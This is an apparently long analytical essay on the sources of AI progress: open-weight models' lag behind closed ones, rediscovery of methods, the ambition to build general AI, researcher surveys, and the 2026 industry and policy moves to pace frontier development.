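The lag looks longer when estimated from the gap in points. The index has recently risen by 14 points a year, so an 8-point gap equals nearly seven months of progress. Sudden jumps by closed models could explain the mismatch, because a jump widens the gap in points immediately, while the gap in months grows only as time passes. Scores are also imprecise. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from April 2026, scored 151.6, with a confidence interval of 148.4 to 159.3, which is wider than the average gap.

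| Measure | Date | Lag of the best open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index | October 2025 | 3 months |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | May 2026 | 4 months |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, one model | June 2026 | 3.4 months |
| Reasoning about furniture assembly | September 2026 | 7 months |
| Cyber capabilities | October 2026 | 6–7 months |

The assembly and cyber figures come from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. The June figure comes from *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026), which reports that Zhipu's GLM-5.2 matched a closed model released 3.4 months earlier but scored 51 when the best closed model scored 60.

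*How far behind are open models* compares public benchmarks with private ones, whose questions developers can't train on, and concludes that the public benchmarks understate open models' lag by almost a factor of two. Private benchmarks can overstate the lag, because some testers run open models through outside hosting services that may degrade their performance.

These lags don't measure how far behind the open community's methods are, because the models also differ in compute. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5, from January 2026, scored 2 points lower than GPT-5 had less than six months earlier, and Epoch AI's data put its training compute at about a ninth to a twelfth of GPT-5's. If better methods cut the compute needed for a given score threefold a year, they would account for less than a twofold saving over that time. The rest of the difference might come from distillation, unusually good methods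 at Moonshot AI, or errors in the compute estimates (Epoch AI labels its GPT-5 figure speculative).

### Catching up and moving the frontier

Open releases spread a model's abilities through its weights, and the methods behind it through the accompanying report. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, the first widely used reasoning model, without explaining in detail how it had trained the model. In January 2025, DeepSeek released R1 with open weights and a report explaining how it had used GRPO to train the model to reason. Epoch AI describes R1 as a rival to o1 at a thirtieth of the cost.

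Other developers then used these methods in their own models. Moonshot AI built Kimi K2 with multi-head latent attention and a mixture-of-experts design close to DeepSeek-V3's, and the Allen Institute for AI used GRPO to train Olmo 3. Neither had to repeat the experiments that led to these methods, which took about 1.6 × 10^23 operations for latent attention alone.

All of this helped developers who were behind. It moves the frontier only if the leaders adopt the methods or a follower overtakes them. Open-weight models have stayed behind on Epoch AI's index, and the leaders rarely disclose what they adopt. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judge in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that recent open models such as GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks that drove Anthropic's revenue growth. But according to Interconnects, a newsletter about open models, closed models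 keep making new, more valuable tasks possible, so open models are always catching up.

A company with a tenth of its rivals' compute could have methods that use each operation more efficiently and still produce a weaker model. Muon, the optimizer from the speedrun, is an example of volunteers inventing something that developers of large models want, but the first companies known to have used it were makers of open-weight models, not the leading closed-model companies.

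Competition from followers may also speed up the leading companies, as Celera may have sped up the public genome project. A company whose lead lasts only four months has more reason to release its next model quickly, but also more reason to keep its methods secret.

### Would companies have found the same ideas?

The value of an open discovery depends on what would have happened without it. Companies might soon have found it themselves. Large developers employ many researchers who work on the same bottlenecks, and they have a clear incentive to find methods that cut the cost of large training runs. Grouped-query attention, for instance, is a compromise between two older forms of attention, and someone else would probably have tried it.

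Open researchers may instead supply ideas that companies aren't looking for. AlexNet came from the University of Toronto, after years in which academics kept working on neural networks while most of industry ignored them. Mixture of experts existed for 26 years before Google adapted it to large language networks in 2017. DeepSeek's engineers drew on warp specialization, a way of dividing work within a chip, which Stanford researchers had published in 2014 for simulations of burning fuel. An AI company would have had no reason to study combustion software, though its engineers could have invented the same technique themselves.

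Independent rediscovery is fairly common in science. In 1922, the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people had made independently. It happens in machine learning too. In 2016, university researchers proposed a simple function for use inside neural networks, and a Japanese group proposed it again early in 2017. Later that year, within about a year and a half of the first proposal, Google researchers found the same function through an automated search and named it Swish. Swish is now part of SwiGLU, one of the methods in Llama 3.

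Reasoning models are a more important but less clear example. Moonshot AI published its method for training one, Kimi k1.5, in the same week that DeepSeek released R1. Mark Chen, OpenAI's research chief, then wrote that DeepSeek had independently found some of the core ideas behind o1. But both Chinese companies knew that o1 existed and that OpenAI had trained it with reinforcement learning, so they knew where to look. Their success shows that a competitor can rebuild a method within months once it knows the method works. It is weaker evidence of how long the idea would have taken to find without that knowledge.

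No study appears to have measured how often AI companies rediscover published methods. This is hard to measure because people stop looking for an idea once they can read about it. Companies could provide better evidence by comparing their dated internal notes with later public papers. A company that found most of the useful methods before outsiders published them would have gained little from the open literature. The comparison would still miss ideas that the company never looked for because a paper had already supplied them.

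The effect of losing university research depends on how long companies would take to find the same methods. Suppose universities account for 19% of algorithmic progress, their share of Barnett's list. If companies would have found each of those methods six months later, the field without universities would be a little over one month behind (19% of six months). With a two-year delay, it would be about four and a half months behind. In both cases, progress would continue at the same rate. If companies never found the methods, progress would slow permanently from threefold a year to about 2.4-fold.

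This calculation assumes that a university method is worth as much as a company method and that other discoveries don't depend on it. The first assumption seems to overstate universities' contribution, since the largest gains in Gundlach's breakdown came from companies. The second seems to understate it, because later methods built on the Montreal group's work on attention. If that work had arrived two years later, the transformer might have been late as well, and the calculation would have attributed that delay to the company that developed the transformer.

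## The ambition to build general AI

The Google team that invented the transformer wanted to improve machine translation. OpenAI built its GPT models on that design in pursuit of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can reason across a wide range of subjects. The researchers who founded the field in the 1950s had a similar aim, but it proved so difficult that most researchers turned to narrower problems. Some of the world's largest companies have since taken it up again. An ambition like this can attract people and money, so it may be responsible for some of the progress that observers credit to a larger community.

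### How the aim spread

Baum (2017), in *A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy*, tried to list every active AGI project and found 45 in 30 countries. Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum (2020), in *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy*, found 72 in 37 countries. Nearly all of this 60% increase came from better searching. The 2020 team also looked through GitHub and Crunchbase, a database of companies, and followed up suggestions from readers. They concluded that 70 projects had been active in 2017. By 2020, 13 of those had stopped and 15 others had started, so the real increase was about 3%.

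Both totals are lower limits, because the researchers used only public information and searched mainly in English. The totals also count every project equally, although the largest had over 100 times as many staff as the smallest. DeepMind and OpenAI were already among the three largest in 2017, so the total could stay the same while the work inside those two companies expanded. Fitzgerald and colleagues also excluded from the 72 many projects that claimed to focus on AGI but showed no other sign of working on it.

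Nobody appears to have repeated the count since 2020. Repeating it would be harder now, because companies that sell AI for everyday work have also taken up the aim. OpenAI's mission is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. Meta, which had mostly published research on narrower problems, announced in 2024 that it would build general intelligence, and a year later promised "personal superintelligence." The Chinese company DeepSeek also names AGI as its goal. Anthropic avoids the term and writes about "transformative AI," but it is building the same kind of system.

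### How an ambition could change the pace

The most obvious way the ambition to build general AI could speed up progress is by attracting talent. Staff at frontier developers has grown two- to threefold a year, but no one seems to have asked new researchers whether they came for the goal, the pay or access to chips. The inactive projects in the 2020 survey show that announcing the goal isn't enough to attract a team.

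There is better evidence that the ambition justified spending on compute. When Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019, the companies said that the money was for building AGI. OpenAI had almost no revenue, so investors had little to judge it by except that goal and some promising research. Today, investors' interest in AGI is hard to separate from their interest in sales. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it listed its shares on 19 November 2026, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), but by then it had large sales. Gundlach and colleagues' results imply that the early spending would have raised measured efficiency even without new ideas.

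A third possibility is that AGI gives scattered groups a shared target. The NanoGPT speedrun shows how useful such a target can be, but its contestants could check a result in minutes, whereas researchers don't agree on what would count as AGI. Even two descriptions of nearly the same goal can produce very different forecasts. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) asked 2,778 researchers when AI would reach human level. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance that by 2047 machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. For the full automation of every occupation, the corresponding year was 2116. In practice, developers' shared targets are benchmarks, and they would probably compete on those without any talk of AGI.

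Lastly, the ambition could start a race. A company that expects the first AGI to be worth more than all later ones has a reason to hurry that an ordinary software company lacks. Races made structural biologists finish sooner and do worse work, but nobody has measured the effect in AI. The best evidence that a race affects the pace of AI work is what developers and their staff said in 2026.

### What researchers credit for progress

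Grace's team also asked what had caused AI progress. Respondents estimated how much less progress there would have been if only half as much of one input had been available over the past decade. The researchers plotted the answers but didn't list the medians, so the table shows only how the inputs ranked. For comparison, its last column gives a rough calculation from figures in earlier sections.

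| Input halved | Loss of progress, as ranked by respondents | Loss implied by measured trends |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in the cost of computing | Largest | 7% |
| Work on larger and more available training datasets | In between | No estimate |
| Funding | In between | 5% |
| Progress in algorithms | Among the smallest | 19% |
| Researcher effort | Among the smallest | 2% |

The calculation starts from the regression for 2012–2023, in which training compute rose about ten-million-fold and methods became about 22,000 times as efficient. It defines total progress as the product of the two, measured on a logarithmic scale. Halving algorithmic progress removes 19% of that total. If computing became 32 times as cheap over the decade, as Moore's Law would suggest, halving that price fall on a logarithmic scale removes 7%. Halving the number of researchers throughout removes only 2%, using the chess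 value of r. The calculation treats halving the funding as halving both chips and researchers.

The respondents' ranking and the calculation differ on algorithms. One reason may be that cheap computing made many of the ideas possible, so respondents credited chips with some of what the calculation attributes to methods. The wording also favored compute. Respondents imagined the cost of computing falling half as far on a logarithmic scale, which would leave researchers with about a sixth of the computing power per dollar. That is a much larger cut than losing half their colleagues.

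Grace and colleagues conclude that respondents thought every input had contributed substantially, which doesn't fit a loss of 2% from halving the number of researchers. Respondents may have been thinking of the immediate slowdown, about 24% with the chess parameters, instead of the lasting one. An unexpectedly large number answered 0% or 100%, so some may also have misread the question. About 15% of the people contacted took part, and industry researchers were underrepresented, so the survey provides little evidence about how the companies with the most compute see their own progress.

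*Forecasting Transformative AI*, a 2019 survey, suggests that researchers considered people scarcer than compute. Of the experts surveyed, 51.2% thought unlimited compute would at least double the rate of progress, and nearly half expected a smaller gain. If people and chips were good substitutes, unlimited compute would mean unlimited research effort. In the equal-weights formula used earlier, an elasticity of 0.5 would give exactly twice the effort, so the typical answer of about a doubling implies that the two are complements. But the experts answered before GPT-3, when few had seen what very large training runs could do.

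Researchers also tend to report that progress is accelerating. In 2023, 60% said their own area had advanced faster in the second half of their time in it, and 17% said the first half. In 2016 the figures were 67% and 10%. The median respondent in 2023 had worked in the area for only five years. Efficiency measurements for the same period don't show acceleration, so these answers aren't good evidence of it. Respondents may remember recent advances better, or may have learned enough by the second half to notice more of them.

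### Do current methods lead to general AI?

Few surveys cover whether current methods are enough to build AGI. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, asked 475 people, mostly academics, about this for a report published in March 2025. About three-quarters thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. The phrase "current approaches" now also covers reasoning training and agents that use tools, so the same people might answer differently today.

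Newer surveys mostly cover when advanced AI will arrive, not how it will be built. The full title of AI Impacts' report on its 2024 survey, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, says that advanced AI is coming "sooner than we thought." In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, a 2026 panel forecast when AI would complete, with 80% success, software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. The median expert said 2030, the median superforecaster (someone with an excellent forecasting record) said 2028, and the public said 2037. Someone could expect AI to reach that level by these dates and still believe that AGI needs a different method.

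Researchers have sometimes predicted much slower AI progress than occurred. In a 2023 survey, their combined forecast was that AI would need 27 years to be able to solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, without further human help. According to the newsletter writer thezvi in *AI #196*, by late November 2026 Claude and Levent Alpoge had proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of those problems, and Anthropic had used Claude to shorten the computer-checkable proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. The proof came about three years after the forecast, though it may not meet the survey's condition because a person took part.

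### The case that the ambition slows discovery

If most researchers pursue AGI through language models, they may neglect methods that would have worked better. *A narrowing of AI research?* (2020), by Joel Klinger and colleagues, tested an early version of this worry by measuring the diversity of topics in AI papers in three ways. Balance is high when papers are spread evenly over topics. The Weitzman measure adds up how different the topics are, regardless of how many papers each one has. The Rao-Stirling measure combines evenness and difference.

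The choice of diversity measure matters. If 90% of researchers moved to language models and the rest kept working on every other topic, balance would fall sharply but the Weitzman measure would hardly change. In Klinger's data, the Weitzman measure grew earlier than the others and then leveled off, though under one measure of the distance between topics it rose again before dropping in 2020. Klinger's team concluded that diversity had stagnated, and that companies' research covered a narrower range of topics than universities' research but had more influence.

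Those data end before ChatGPT's release. The conference topics traced up to 2025 show an abrupt surge in work on language models, which would lower balance, though some older subjects kept growing. The AGI projects narrowed more clearly. Two of the four largest in 2020, the Human Brain Project and Blue Brain, were academic attempts in Switzerland to model the brain. Both have ended, and the other two, OpenAI and DeepMind, build mostly on the transformer. The brain projects had fixed-term public funding, so their closure is only weak evidence that language models crowded them out.

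*Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) objects to the goal itself, arguing that talk of AGI worsens six traps that hinder good goal-setting. One is the illusion of consensus, in which people use the same word and wrongly assume that they want the same thing, as the gap between the 2047 and 2116 forecasts illustrates. The paper recommends several specific scientific, engineering and social goals instead of a single one, and, if the field needs a unifying goal, supporting and benefiting people.

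Defenders of the ambition can answer that one general system now translates, summarizes and programs, tasks that each once needed a separate research program. The goal was vague, but pursuing it helped with many specific ones. This argument is strong for tasks that involve text and code, but weaker for problems that language models handle badly, since a vague goal gives nobody a particular reason to work on them.

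The computer scientist Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, objects on technical grounds. He argues that a system trained mainly to predict the next word learns about the physical world only through what people have written, while a young child takes in far more information by seeing. Language models also write one word at a time, so an early mistake can throw off everything after it. LeCun wants systems that learn from video by predicting its important features and ignoring details nobody could predict, then use that knowledge to plan. If he is right, much of the field's growth since 2022 has gone into an approach that can't produce general AI.

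The argument about accumulating mistakes is weaker now that reasoning models have learned to check and correct long chains of work. The argument about the physical world is harder to dismiss, because the clearest recent gains are in mathematics and programming, and success there doesn't show that the same training would teach a robot to wire a house.

Concentration also lowers λ, because teams that modify the same design duplicate one another's work more often. The benefit of sharing each improvement probably outweighs this duplication while the design still has room to improve. Once the design can't be improved further, a field with few alternatives has to rebuild the skills and software for another approach before it can progress again.

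### Did the ambition come before the advances?

DeepMind's founders started the company in 2010, two years before AlexNet, to build general AI. But several major advances came from people working on narrower problems.

| Advance | Who made it | Immediate aim |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, 2012 | University of Toronto | Image recognition |
| Transformer, 2017 | Google | Translation |
| GPT-3, 2020 | OpenAI, on Baum's 2017 list | General-purpose language model, as a step toward AGI |
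| ChatGPT, 2022 | OpenAI | Making its language model useful to the public |

The company that made the advances of 2020 and 2022 already had the ambition to build general AI. That ambition very likely affected when the advances happened, because a company that only wanted better translation had less reason to pay for a model as large as GPT-3. There is no sign that the ambition mattered for the advances of 2012 and 2017. The number of AGI projects barely changed between 2017 and 2020, so the advances of those years can't have come from many more groups adopting the aim, but they could have come from a few groups with much larger budgets.

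Opinion in the wider field shifted after the advances. In 2016, researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2061. In 2022, after the transformer and GPT-3 but before ChatGPT, the forecast was still 2060. A year later it was 2047. Most researchers therefore became more optimistic only after a product had shown the public what the methods could do. Companies such as Meta also declared their aim of building general AI after ChatGPT, so the spread of this ambition can't explain the progress before then. It may have sped up later progress, but ChatGPT's success also brought in revenue, students and chips, which could have had the same effect.

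### The 2026 calls to slow down

In July 2026, staff at the leading companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to deliberately pace automated AI development. *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) reported signatures from employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. The total later reached 1,171. The signatories include OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and an Anthropic co-founder, Jared Kaplan.

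The statement attributes the pace to the prospect that AI systems may soon automate AI research and to "intense competitive pressure", which discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. It doesn't mention the size of the research community or the flow of open publications. The signatories work at frontier companies, so they are well placed to describe the competition but less well placed to judge how much their employers depend on outsiders' ideas. People also tend to overrate the importance of their own workplace.

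By August, the AI frontier was unusually quiet. Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, compared the lull to a yellow flag in motor racing, when drivers slow down and may not overtake, but noted that the companies had no formal agreement to slow down. On 12 September, the four biggest laboratories endorsed a slower pace within nine hours of one another (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). They signed a voluntary accord at the White House later that month. Eleven weeks after the September statements, there were still no new laws, according to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), which reprints an article from the news site Axios.

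On 30 November, Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next flagship model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He denied that a safety incident was the cause and said Anthropic wanted stronger safeguards first. UA.News reports that dozens of engineers had already moved from improving the models' abilities to safety and security, and that more than 100 other employees were following. Smaller-scale research continued, and Amodei expected it to make up for some of the delay, but not nearly all.

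This is useful evidence because it is a decision rather than just an opinion. Anthropic slowed down alone, less than two weeks after selling shares to the public, so a pause is possible despite competition. Amodei's expectation also suggests that Anthropic's progress depends heavily on large training runs, which smaller experiments can't fully replace. But people and compute changed at the same time, so even Anthropic couldn't tell from the episode how much each contributes.

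A six-week delay pushes back a company's schedule but may not change its later rate of progress. Amodei's proposed law could have a more lasting effect, because it would make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help build the next one. If a company would otherwise produce a new generation every six months, and nothing useful happened during the wait, the cycle would grow to eight or nine months and progress would slow by 25% to 33%. The real effect would be smaller, because people and older models would keep working.

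David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture," meaning rules that favor the companies that asked for them. He argues that large laboratories can afford audits and tests, while the many firms that build small custom models can't. If he is right, the rules could shrink the part of the field that adapts open models. According to Ya Libnan, AI safety advocates reply that models anyone can download and customize carry their own risks, because users can remove many of the safeguards.

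Despite the calls, OpenAI released Astra 6.2 and Sol 6.2 in the autumn. thezvi's *AI #197* describes GPT-6.2 Astra as the latest frontier model, smarter than its predecessor but less useful in many ways. OpenAI's leaders also proposed limits on how far a superintelligence's abilities could exceed people's, with developers proving their safeguards before each step.

OpenAI published how the perplexity of its pretrained models had improved over time, proposed the measure as a way to help pace frontier development, and asked other developers to publish theirs. Lower perplexity can come from better methods or from more compute, so the trend can't be used alone to measure how fast algorithms are improving. If companies also disclosed the training compute for each model and tested on the same text, outsiders could estimate the compute-equivalent gain from one model to the next. They would still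 need to know how many people had worked on each model to learn what the researchers added.
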